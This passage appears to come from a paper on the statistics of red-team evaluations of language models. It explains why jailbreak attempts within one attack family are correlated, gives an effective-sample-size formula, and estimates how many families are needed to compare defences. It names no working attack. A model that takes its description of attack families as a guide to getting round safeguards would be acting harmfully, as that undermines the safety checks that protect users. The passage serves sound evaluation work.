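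Attempts within one attack family aren't independent, however, because a model that falls for one version will often fall for the next. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of attacks in which the prompts all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added to it. If there are K families with m attempts each, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family, the attempts are worth only

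n_effective = Km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine families with 100 attempts each make 900 attempts, but if ρ is 0.05 they count as about 151. Even unlimited attempts on those nine families would never count as more than 9/0.05, or 180.

Testing every arm on the same families recovers some of the loss, because a family that is hard for one arm is often hard for the others. The number of families needed then depends on how much the difference between two arms varies from family to family. If its standard deviation is 10 points, detecting an average difference of 5 points takes (2.8 × 10/5)², or about 32 families. With 12 families, the number in *Beyond AUROC*, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. It would easily confirm a gap as large as the 45 points Wang and colleagues found between refusals and guideline reasoning, but it could easily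 miss one the size of the 7.4-point gap between genuine and shuffled explanations in GPT-3.
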